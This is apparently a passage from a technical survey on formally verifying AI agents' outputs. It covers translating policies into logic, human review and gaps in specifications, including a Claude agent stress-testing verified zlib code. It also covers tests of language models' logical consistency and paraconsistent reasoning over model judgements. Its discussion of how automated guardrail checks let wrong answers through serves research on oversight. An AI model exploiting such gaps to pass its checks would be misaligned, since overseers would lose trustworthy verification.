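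Acar and Goldweber tested voting on 20 AWS security properties, and experts judged the results. Choosing the largest group of equivalent formulas was unsafe in five cases, meaning the resulting formula did not guarantee the property. Asking a model to pick the most consistent candidate was unsafe in two cases.

Their own method uses a solver to order the candidates by strength. One of their examples is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", in a setting that demands two independent layers of protection. The two strongest candidates require certificates from both client and server, plus either a signed token or an approved network address. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credential. Starting from the strongest candidates, the method asks a language model at each step whether the extra cases allowed by the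 next weaker candidate would still meet the requirement. Certificates alone are a single layer, so the answer here is no, and the method keeps both of the strongest candidates.

A second search starts from the weakest candidate to find what the requirement definitely implies, and it stops at the certificates. A person can resolve the gap between the two results by saying whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer would do.

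This method made no unsafe choice in the 20 cases. When the same model judged each whole formula instead of the difference between two formulas, it made an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every candidate in six more. On another 152 statements, a model flagged suspicious choices, and Acar and Goldweber confirmed three as unsafe. They inspected only the flagged choices, so there may be more unsafe ones. Their safety proof assumes that the model never wrongly accepts a step, but a wrong rejection only leaves a stricter formula than necessary.

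### Having a person review the result

The last check is review by a person who knows what the requirement is for and can read the formula or a reliable English version of it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 460 items with 4,982 links between phrases in the informal statements and parts of the formal ones, because a single verdict on a whole statement does not show which expression is wrong. A reviewer at the payroll company could likewise match each phrase in the handbook to a clause in the formula. Unmatched phrases or clauses may point to requirements that were omitted or invented in the translation.

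Review can find errors in a formalisation that a kernel cannot. *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for coding tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. One agent writes a Lean specification from the description without seeing the tests, another formalises the tests, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. On tasks with errors deliberately added to the tests, the system proved a conflict in up to 51.1% of cases. A manual audit of 60 of these proofs found the formalisation faithful in 52, although the kernel had accepted all 60.

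Review also improves a translation, but it takes time. An and colleagues compared the automatic translation of the airline's refund policy with a version that people had revised for several hours. On 62 test statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid statements that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the tests had not been used in the revision. For larger collections, people may only be able to review a sample. In *RAISE* (2026), which trains models to write access policies, a solver checks every training scenario, but a language model and human reviewers compare only a sample with the written requirements.

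### What nobody specified

A specification can be accurate and still leave out something important. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere:

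- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems. It tried to reserve as much memory as a file's header asked for, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes crashed the program.
- The Lean runtime, C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes of data. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more data into them.

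Neither bug contradicts the theorem. To rule out the crash, somebody would have had to specify how the archive reader handles hostile files. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, and it affected all versions of Lean 4 up to that time. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send anything.

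A specification may also be too narrow because it was written for another purpose. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, starts from the small test programs that open-source projects already use to feed random data to their libraries. An agent proves that such a test program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example where this proof is not enough. Its test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and never crashes. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, as the library allows, reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof misses this bug because it covers only one way of using the library. Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make every legal sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries, though proofs about them are harder.

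### Putting a verified result into words

An agent can have the right formula and a valid proof and still overstate the result. "This test program never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes" easily becomes "the library is verified", and Lim and colleagues warn that such a label creates a false sense of assurance. The payroll agent could leave out that its answer depends on the three rules, or report "no contractor can read payroll" as "contractors cannot access sensitive data".

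One safeguard is to have ordinary code insert the property, the premises and any limits into a fixed sentence template. If a language model rephrases the resulting sentence, the agent can translate the new version into logic and check that the proved formula implies it, which lets the summary claim less than the proof but not more. The check adds another translation that can go wrong, as two systems that check agents' prose illustrate.

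Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked an agent to explain 20 bugs in which a program used a variable with no initial value. A language model extracted formal facts from each explanation, such as "the value of this variable flows to that line", and a logic program checked whether the facts established a cause of the bug. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The check confirmed only 18 of these 88, mostly because the extraction left out facts. Repeating the extraction up to five times and combining the results raised this to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs.

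In a second experiment, the agent judged whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent and was wrong about eight. The check caught six of these errors, in all of which the agent had wrongly called the fragments equivalent. It also rejected three correct answers. Sistla and colleagues did not compare the extracted facts with the code in either experiment and left that to future work. The check therefore shows that an agent's claims support its conclusion, but not that the claims are true.

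Amazon's service checks a chatbot's answer against a translated policy. Three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares their translations. By default, all three must agree. The service then approves the answer only if the policy and the premises together imply the conclusion. In one example, a chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted this answer, but the solver found a combination of cash and park credits that costs about $35.34.

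AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' paper, the figure above 99% is for what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The service judged 563 answers three times each, and 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%.

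The service made the right decision 42.4% of the time, which is accuracy in the usual sense. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. An and colleagues chose their measure because companies want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval, and a rejected answer can be revised or sent to an employee. This aim is reasonable, but a customer who reads "99% accuracy" would expect something quite different.

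In the same experiment, the service made 27 wrong approvals with a single translation and 10 when three different models had to agree. Requiring agreement also cut the number of valid answers approved from 317 to 169. All three models used the same automatic translation of each policy, which nobody had reviewed, so their agreement offered no protection against mistakes in it.

### How much people still have to judge

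The argument for human review is that specifications can be much shorter than proofs. A typical OSS-Verify proof has about 600,000 lines, and almost none of them need human review if the statement and the model of the computer are right. The lean-zip theorem is four lines long, and the definitions behind Philipp's SAT checkers are short enough to read in an afternoon.

Lim and colleagues reply that the difficulty has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. Short statements can also hide a lot, as the lean-zip theorem does. Other specifications are long. Amazon's service turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, who leads Amazon's work in this area, says two of the biggest challenges are formalisation and getting groups of people to agree on rules and how to interpret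 them.

The airline's policy shows why the second problem is separate. It says passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. A formula that includes them and one that excludes them would both be fair translations, and only the airline can choose between them.

Review therefore works best where a specification uses established concepts, such as a satisfying assignment, which a reviewer can look up in a textbook. The payroll company first has to decide what its own rules mean, including whether external auditors may read payroll, before anyone writes a clause about them.

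## Testing whether a language model has a consequence relation

Once the payroll company has decided what its rules mean, it could skip the formulas and ask the language model directly whether a contractor can read payroll. It could also let the model and a solver build on each other's conclusions. Proving such an exchange safe requires a consequence relation for both the model and the solver. A SAT solver uses the classical one, but a language model has none built in, so a designer would have to define one from the model's behaviour.

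### An attempted definition

We can say that X follows from the premises G, for a given model, if the model affirms X when given G, but we must specify how G is written as a prompt and what counts as affirming X. G is a set of statements, while a prompt is a piece of text. The company's three rules form one set, but they can appear in six orders, and each rule has many English wordings. "Affirms" could mean that the model answers "yes" once, answers "yes" in most of 30 runs, or gives "yes" a probability above some threshold. Each choice produces a different relation.

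Sampling alone can change the result a great deal. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports runs of Claude Opus 5 on 30 flawed versions of engineering problems. The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, and 12 in a later run.

Even after the designer fixes the model version, the template, the order of the premises and the threshold, the resulting relation must still satisfy reflexivity, monotonicity and cut to be a consequence relation.

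Reflexivity requires the model to affirm every premise in the prompt. A model could do this by copying the premises, but it may reject one that conflicts with its training, such as "Paris is in Germany". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' prior beliefs influenced the conclusions they drew from stated rules. Rewording can also cause failures, since a model that affirms "Ana is an auditor" may deny "It is not the case that Ana is not an auditor", which is equivalent in classical logic.

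Monotonicity requires that a conclusion still follow when any premise is added, even an irrelevant one. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work in which irrelevant information, premise order or framing changed models' answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured the effect in *Is This Your Final Answer?* by putting a neutral sentence before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and found that answers which shifted less were more likely to be correct.

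Sensible default reasoning, such as a court's presumption of innocence, also violates monotonicity, so logicians study weaker conditions for it. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* replaces monotonicity with cautious monotonicity, under which, if B and C both plausibly follow from A, then C still follows from A and B together. Together with the cut rule, this means that learning something you already expected changes none of your conclusions. A designer can test a model for this by adding one of its conclusions to the premises, asking the other questions again, and checking whether the answers change.

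*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that laws of this kind hold if a fixed ranking of possible situations determines the conclusions and new premises only rule situations out. But nothing guarantees that a language model keeps such a ranking fixed, since an added sentence could also change which situations it treats as most plausible.

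Cut fails even for an ideal reasoner if "affirms" means "gives a probability of at least 0.9". Suppose that φ has probability 0.9 given G, that ψ has probability 0.9 given G and φ, and that ψ is false whenever φ is false. The reasoner affirms φ from G, and ψ from G and φ. But ψ has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 given G alone, so the reasoner does not affirm ψ from G.

Real models also contradict themselves across chains of comparisons. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare dates, places and family relationships, then looked for cycles such as "A is before B, B is before C, C is before A". None of the models, all from 2024 and 2025, was fully consistent. For o4-mini, one of the better ones, the estimated share of date comparisons that would have to change to remove the cycles ranged from 3.7% to 14.7%.

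### Outputs, stated beliefs and instructed reasoning

The definition must also specify which behaviour counts. A designer could look at what the model writes while doing a task, the beliefs it states when asked how likely a claim is, or how it reasons when prompted to follow a particular logic.

Different ways of reading a model's judgments can give different results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. The probabilities of the two statements should add up to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.293 when they took the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them as numbers. Bao and colleagues found that on questions whose correct answer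 was "undefined", 80% of DeepSeek-R1 32B's reasoning texts reached that conclusion, but only 26% ended with the matching answer option.

For an agent, written output matters most because the verifier receives it. Instructed reasoning is the strongest candidate for a real consequence relation, but that relation belongs to the logic named in the prompt. The model is one implementation of that logic, so a designer can test the model against a solver or use the solver instead.

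### What goes wrong in composition

To say that a system is sound, we need a fixed class of interpretations, such as all assignments of truth values, and nobody has specified one for a language model's answers. Wu and colleagues suggest treating different contexts as samples from different possible worlds, so that a prompt entails an answer to the extent that the answer stays the same across contexts. But a context, such as a remark about tourists, doesn't settle which statements are true, as an interpretation would. Under their definition, a model that gave the same wrong answer in every context would also count as having made a valid inference.

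Without soundness, a model can pass a contradiction to a verifier. In classical logic, any statement q then follows:

1. p and ¬p, the premises.
2. p ∨ q, from p.
3. q, from p ∨ q and ¬p.

According to *Paraconsistent Logics*, this argument seems to date from the twelfth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that classical logic and most standard alternatives accept its conclusion. Some logics tolerate contradictions by rejecting the argument.

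Suppose the payroll agent asks a language model whether Ben holds the audit role and later whether it is true that he does not. If the model answers "no" both times, the agent's code records ¬a and then a, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every query that includes both clauses. Based on first-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of Li and colleagues' 480 pairs.

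Testing whether the premises are satisfiable exposes the contradiction but doesn't show which answer was wrong. It also can't detect false answers that are consistent with each other.

### Equivalent questions, different answers

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. One reformulation changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

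GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 86.6% of the families (95% interval about ±3.6 percentage points). If each of the five answers in a family had independently had a 98.9% chance of being right, about 95% of the families would have been consistent. On the 50 families with nested negation, the model was consistent on 50%, with an interval from roughly 36% to 64%. Because one wrong answer makes a family inconsistent, this result could come from as few as 25 errors in 250 answers.

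A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation to 94% but cut its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" on 119 of those 250 questions. Its overall score stayed at 86.6%, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 60.3% to 85.4% with the same setting. o4-mini scored highest, at 96.9%. Gu and Chen also tested Claude Sonnet 4 (86.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (89.4%). They generated the questions from templates, so the scores may not carry over to questions about a staff handbook.

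This measure mixes inconsistency with error, because a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout a family would also fail. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead counted how often an answer changed, whether or not it was right. They rewrote premises using standard equivalences, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". The answers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when the same model answered the original problems twice. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt barely changed accuracy on the rewritten problems, which rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

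### Which "not" a model follows

A model may also be consistent but use a different logic from the verifier's. Bao and colleagues test this with NAF-Bench, a set of logic programs in which "not" has several legitimate readings. Suppose the company's directory contains two rules:

- on_duty(ana) if not on_duty(ben).
- on_duty(ben) if not on_duty(ana).

Whether Ana is on duty depends on the reading:

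- Negation as failure: the program tries to prove that Ben is on duty, for which it must first settle whether Ana is, so the search never ends.
- Well-founded: the answer is "undefined", because neither fact has support outside the loop.
- Credulous: the answer is yes, because Ana is on duty in at least one answer set. There are two answer sets here, one with Ana on duty and one with Ben.
- Skeptical: the answer is no, because Ana is not on duty in every answer set.

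The main test contains 120 programs. Bao and colleagues translated each one into English and asked about it five times, once under each of four readings and once without naming a reading. Solvers supplied the correct answers.

When the prompt named a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. o4-mini also did well but scored only 81% on the well-founded reading, often because it answered "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

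When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all 120 programs, but their shared default matched none of the four readings. Both models gave a definite answer when all answer sets agreed and otherwise chose "cannot be determined", including when no answer set existed. Developers who connect either model to a logic program should therefore name the reading in the prompt, even though the default is stable.

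Bao and colleagues also put the same rules in four different orders. The open models changed their answers in 54% to 67% of cases, o4-mini in 15%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. For the last two models and this kind of problem, a prompt that names a reading comes close to defining a consequence relation. But all the programs in the main test had the same depth and width, so the perfect scores may not extend to larger programs.

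The weaker models did better when they only translated the English into a logic program and a solver then found the answer. On 44 other programs, this raised Qwen2.5-coder 32B's score from 59% to 95% and Llama3-8B's from 49% to 74%.

### Consistency of probabilities

Other tests use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examined pre-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. One constraint it tested is that a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" should also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". The study used next-word probabilities to estimate whether a model accepts a statement, then counted how often the model satisfied the constraint better than chance.

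Larger models often did worse. For implications like the one about dogs, Gemma 3's score fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. For chains of two facts, it fell from 81.0% to 40.4%, and the other two families also declined overall. The larger Gemma models tended to give the specific word more probability than the general one, plausibly because people are more likely to write "dog" than "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, but the result does show that a designer can't read a model's beliefs directly from its next-word probabilities.

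Newer models do better when they state probabilities explicitly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z), summed over the possible values of z.

For example, X might be a claim by a source who may be careful or careless, and the prompt includes the source's track record. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely X was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely X was if the source was careful or if the source was careless. The first answer should equal the probability of X computed from the others. The average gap between the two was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

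Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. Averaging several answers reduces instability but doesn't remove an inconsistency that appears in every wording. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent inconsistencies that would typically amount to 7 to 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol had a small one, and the result for Claude Opus 5.5 was compatible with no persistent inconsistency. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an agent can use a gap as a warning without knowing the right answer.

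Subject matter still affects recent models' performance. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compares formal and biological versions of a problem in which the model must satisfy as many constraints as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 found the best solution in every formal case but in only 38 of 48 cases with neutral biological wording. However, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers to 15 questions about bird flu kept a similar meaning over 30 repeats and five reformulations. This is evidence of stability, but answers can have similar meanings without obeying a logic.

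### Replies, and what they let a verifier assume

People are inconsistent too, and some models may be more consistent than they are. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. But a company records who said what and asks for a second signature when the stakes are high, rather than treating everything that follows from an employee's remarks as established. The comparison with people therefore justifies treating a model's answers as testimony, but not assuming that they are true or consistent.

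A fixed model with fixed decoding gives exactly one output for each prompt, so the attempted definition does pick out a relation between texts. But a table of random answers would do the same, so this isn't enough to make it a consequence relation. The verifier may assume only that this version of the model returned "yes" to this exact prompt, which the agent can log. It can't assume the same answer to an equivalent prompt. The company could always sort the premises and use one template, so that their original order no longer matters, but this doesn't show that the chosen order gives the right answer.

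Even the access-control formula "A says s" assumes too much of a language model, because it treats a principal's statements as closed under consequence. A model that affirmed both p and ¬p would then count as saying everything.

Training can improve consistency, but the gains may be narrow. Bao and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on solver-checked reasoning and raised its accuracy on the well-founded reading from 41% to 91%. The training brought no gain when the same problems appeared in an abstract wording absent from the training data. Liu and colleagues reduced inconsistency by giving models a decision diagram of each problem. All equivalent versions of a problem have the same diagram, but a program that has the diagram can usually compute the answer without the model.

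From a trained model's test results, a verifier can assume an error rate for similar questions, which is weaker than a rule without exceptions. If 1 in 1,000 pairs of answers is contradictory, an agent that stores 1,000 independent pairs has a 63% chance of storing at least one contradiction, from which any statement can be derived in classical logic.

### Probabilities in place of deductions

The most ambitious reply gives up deduction and requires coherent probabilities instead. Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.7 and ¬p a probability of 0.6. A trader can sell the model a bet on p for 0.70 and a bet on ¬p for 0.60, each of which pays 1 if it wins. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader collects 1.30, pays out 1 and keeps 0.30 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

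*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines understanding by degree. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader betting against it on at most k logically related statements can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. The limit k is necessary because checking the coherence of all statements at once is NP-complete, and no known method for solving such problems is always fast.

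Dragonevskiy also proves that learning to predict text perfectly can produce incoherence. Suppose 80% of formal texts and 20% of informal texts assert p, and the rest deny it. A perfect predictor gives p a probability of 0.8 in a formal prompt and 0.2 in an informal one, so a trader can exploit the difference. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts the texts correctly. The theorem applies only to models trained solely to predict text, so further training with a different objective can remove the effect.

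Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by penalizing it whenever its probabilities let a bettor guarantee a profit. In a first version, half the runs ended with probabilities that were coherent but no longer tracked the truth, such as 0.5 for every statement. Dragonevskiy then also rewarded accuracy on known facts. The median guaranteed profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained only on the task, with no loss of accuracy. With 7 billion parameters, however, the probabilities in one of four runs still stopped tracking the truth.

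If a model's probabilities are approximately coherent, doubt grows at a limited rate along a chain of inferences. Let d be the doubt about the starting statement, meaning 1 minus its probability. Each step uses at most m further premises, each with doubt at most ε, and may violate the inference rule by at most δ. After n steps, the doubt about the conclusion is at most

d + n(mε + δ).

With d = 0.01, m = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the doubt after ten steps is at most 0.16. After 66 steps the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

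A verifier that calculates with probabilities could use this bound, but it would still need evidence that the starting probabilities match reality. A classical verifier couldn't use it, since it has no way to accept a premise with probability 0.99.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies a similar idea to mathematical statements. Its probabilities change over time so that no trader with a fast algorithm can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee concerns the long run, so a verifier can't use it to judge whether today's probability for a particular statement is reliable. Nobody has shown that a language model satisfies it.

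### A test protocol

A builder who wants to rely on a language model's inferences can measure how often they break the rules of the intended logic. For the payroll agent and classical logic, the test could run as follows:

1. Fix the model version, prompt template, decoding settings and rule for reading an answer. Any later change requires a new test.
2. Sample several hundred premise sets from the rules and facts that the agent will meet. For each, use a solver to find one statement that follows and one that does not.
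3. Ask each question in equivalent forms. Change the order of the premises, use the contrapositive of a rule, add a double negation and ask about the opposite statement. Start a new conversation each time.
4. Add satisfiable premises about unrelated matters, which should change no answer. Then add relevant ones, after which a statement that followed before must still follow.
5. Test chains. Ask whether φ follows from G, whether ψ follows from G and φ, and whether ψ follows from G alone. If the model affirms the first two but not the third, cut has failed. Include chains as long as any the agent will use.
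6. Repeat some prompts unchanged, on different days, to measure how much answers vary on their own.
7. Report a failure rate with a 95% interval for each kind of test, along with the share of correct answers and the share of "cannot be determined".

The test should also report the share of correct answers, because a model that always answered "cannot be determined" would never contradict itself. Confidence intervals should treat each premise set as one unit, since errors on questions about the same premises tend to occur together. Bao and colleagues do this by resampling whole programs instead of single prompts.

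Suppose the model fails on 6 of 300 premise sets. Its estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If it fails on none, the builder can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 premise sets without a failure. These figures apply only to questions like the sampled ones, so they don't cover a user who keeps rewording a request until the model gives the wrong answer.

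## Using a model's judgements as premises

An agent can leave all the inference to a solver and ask a language model only for facts. Under Rule 3 of the payroll example, no contractor holds the audit role. The company may want to check this against its contracts, which describe each person's duties in prose. A model can read Ben's contract and judge whether he is an auditor, and the solver can work out what follows.

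Monotonicity and cut then hold again, because the solver's logic has both. But the model's answers may be false or contradict each other. One design changes the logic to limit the damage from a contradiction. Another keeps classical logic and lists the model's judgements among the certificate's assumptions.

### Asking for verification and refutation separately

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a method they first presented in 2025. A language model decides the atomic formulas, which are statements without logical signs, such as auditor(ben). For each one, the system works as follows:

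1. It turns the formula into text.
2. It asks the model whether it can verify the statement. The reply must end with "verified" or "cannot verify".
3. In a separate prompt, it asks whether the model can refute the statement. The reply must end with "refuted" or "cannot refute".
4. It asks each question three times and takes the majority answer.
5. It stores the pair of answers permanently. Every later step reads the stored pair and does not ask again.

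A statement that the model verifies and cannot refute counts as true, and one that it refutes and cannot verify counts as false. The model may also do both, which Allen and colleagues call a glut, or neither, which they call a gap. If a reply contains none of the required phrases, perhaps because the request timed out, the verification or refutation result is "undefined", though this never happened in their tests.

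The four main outcomes match the truth values of a logic that Nuel Belnap published in 1977. *Multiple-valued Logics* illustrates it with a computer that gets its facts from several agents, each reliable on the whole but sometimes wrong. If one agent tells the computer that p is true and another tells it that p is false, the computer should not infer every other statement from the contradiction.

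### How the logic contains a contradiction

Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, which is one where a contradiction does not imply everything. Each formula has a verified half and a refuted half. Leaving undefined values aside, the rules are:

- ¬φ swaps the two halves of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ is verified if both parts are, and refuted if either part is.
- φ ∨ ψ is verified if either part is, and refuted if both parts are.

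A formula φ follows from premises Γ if every interpretation that verifies all of Γ also verifies φ. This definition does not directly use the refuted halves.

In classical logic, we can derive an arbitrary q from p and ¬p by inferring p ∨ q from p, then q from p ∨ q and ¬p. Suppose p is both verified and refuted, while q is only refuted. Then p, ¬p and p ∨ q are all verified, but q is not, so the last step is invalid.

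Ordinary arguments also need the step that this logic gives up. The payroll proof uses it to get from ¬c ∨ ¬f and c to ¬f. In this logic ¬f does not follow, because c might be both verified and refuted. The company would have to write the rule with the logic's restricted quantifier, as "every contractor is outside the finance group". That rule allows the step from "Ben is a contractor" to "Ben is outside the finance group", but not from "Ana is in the finance group" to "Ana is not a contractor", so the company would have to write down each direction it needs.

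Conclusions still follow from a contested premise. If the model both verifies and refutes auditor(ben), a rule that every auditor can enter the records room still yields that Ben can enter it. The contradiction does not affect conclusions about Ana, but the conclusion about Ben follows as validly as any other. Before acting on a conclusion, an agent therefore has to trace it back to the stored pairs and check that none of them is a glut (both verified and refuted).

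### What the soundness and completeness theorems guarantee

An LLM-grounded interpretation takes the value of every atomic formula from the stored answers. Let Γ be a finite set of formulas, and let Γ ⊢ φ mean that the proof system derives φ from Γ. Allen and colleagues prove two theorems:

- Soundness: if Γ ⊢ φ, then every LLM-grounded interpretation that verifies Γ also verifies φ.
- Completeness: if every LLM-grounded interpretation that verifies Γ also verifies φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

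The proof compares these interpretations with the ordinary ones for the same logic:

1. A store of answers gives each atomic formula one fixed pair. An ordinary interpretation does the same, and the rules for ¬, ∧ and ∨ then settle all longer formulas. Every LLM-grounded interpretation is therefore an ordinary one.
2. In the other direction, take any ordinary interpretation and copy its values into the store before reasoning begins. The system finds every answer there and never calls the model. Every ordinary interpretation is therefore an LLM-grounded one.
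3. Both kinds of interpretation give the same consequences. Thomas Ferguson had already proved soundness and completeness for the ordinary kind in 2021, so both properties carry over.

The second step shows that the theorems hold for any fixed table of answers, even one filled in at random. They guarantee that the inference is valid but not that the premises are true, a distinction Allen and colleagues also make. "Sound and complete" describes the proof system, which had both properties before anyone connected a language model to it.

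The theorems also depend on answers staying the same throughout the reasoning, which the store ensures by keeping the first result. If the model would verify a statement in 60% of runs, the majority of three answers is "verified" with a probability of about 65%, and the store keeps whichever result came up as if it were settled. If Ben's contract changes, the old pair stays until something clears it. If the same fact has two names, such as auditor(ben) and does_audits(ben), it has two entries, which can disagree without causing a conflict in the logic.

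The other condition is faithful wording: the text the model judges must have the same meaning as the formula. The implementation gives the model the formula itself, such as "Nonaddictive(valium)". This works when the names are ordinary words and the model knows the subject, but a name such as "rxn_4521" would probably produce a gap. So would auditor(ben), since no model has learned about Ben in training. The payroll agent would have to include the contract in both prompts. Allen and colleagues suggest retrieving documents for this purpose, and the theorems still apply if the agent stores the answers.

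### How often the two answers conflict

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs each from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for right answers and another for wrong answers, then averages the two.

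Asking both questions raised macro-F1 by about six points over a single true-or-false question. For the three larger models, it rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on GPQA and from 0.66 to 0.74 on SimpleQA. But the higher scores cover only the claims with a clean pair, about 54% of the total, in which the model verified or refuted the answer but did not do both. The single question covered practically all the claims. Most judges would score better after setting aside their hardest cases, and the comparison did not include a single-question judge that dropped its least confident answers. The result is therefore good evidence that clean pairs are more reliable than the average answer, but weak evidence that asking twice, which takes twice the compute, is the best way to find the reliable ones.

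The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims. At that rate, if the claims are independent, the probability that none of 20 claims is both verified and refuted is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. A classical solver that took every answer as a premise would almost always start from a contradiction. The paraconsistent logic can still reason from contradictory premises, but it cannot supply the missing facts. If 54% of claims have clean pairs, a conclusion that needs five independent claims has clean pairs for all five about 5% of the time.

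These rates depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 6% of SimpleQA claims with a short prompt and on 56% with a longer one. The longer prompt told it to look for positive evidence in one conversation and build a case against the answer in the other. Across all models and prompts, the rate ran from 3.5% to 62%. At 4% per claim, a set of 20 claims would contain no contradictions 44% of the time. The difference between prompts suggests that the instructions caused many of the gluts, though Allen and colleagues regard gluts as real inconsistencies in a model's knowledge, which no rewording of the claim can resolve. A builder should measure the rate again with a current model and the exact prompts the agent will use.

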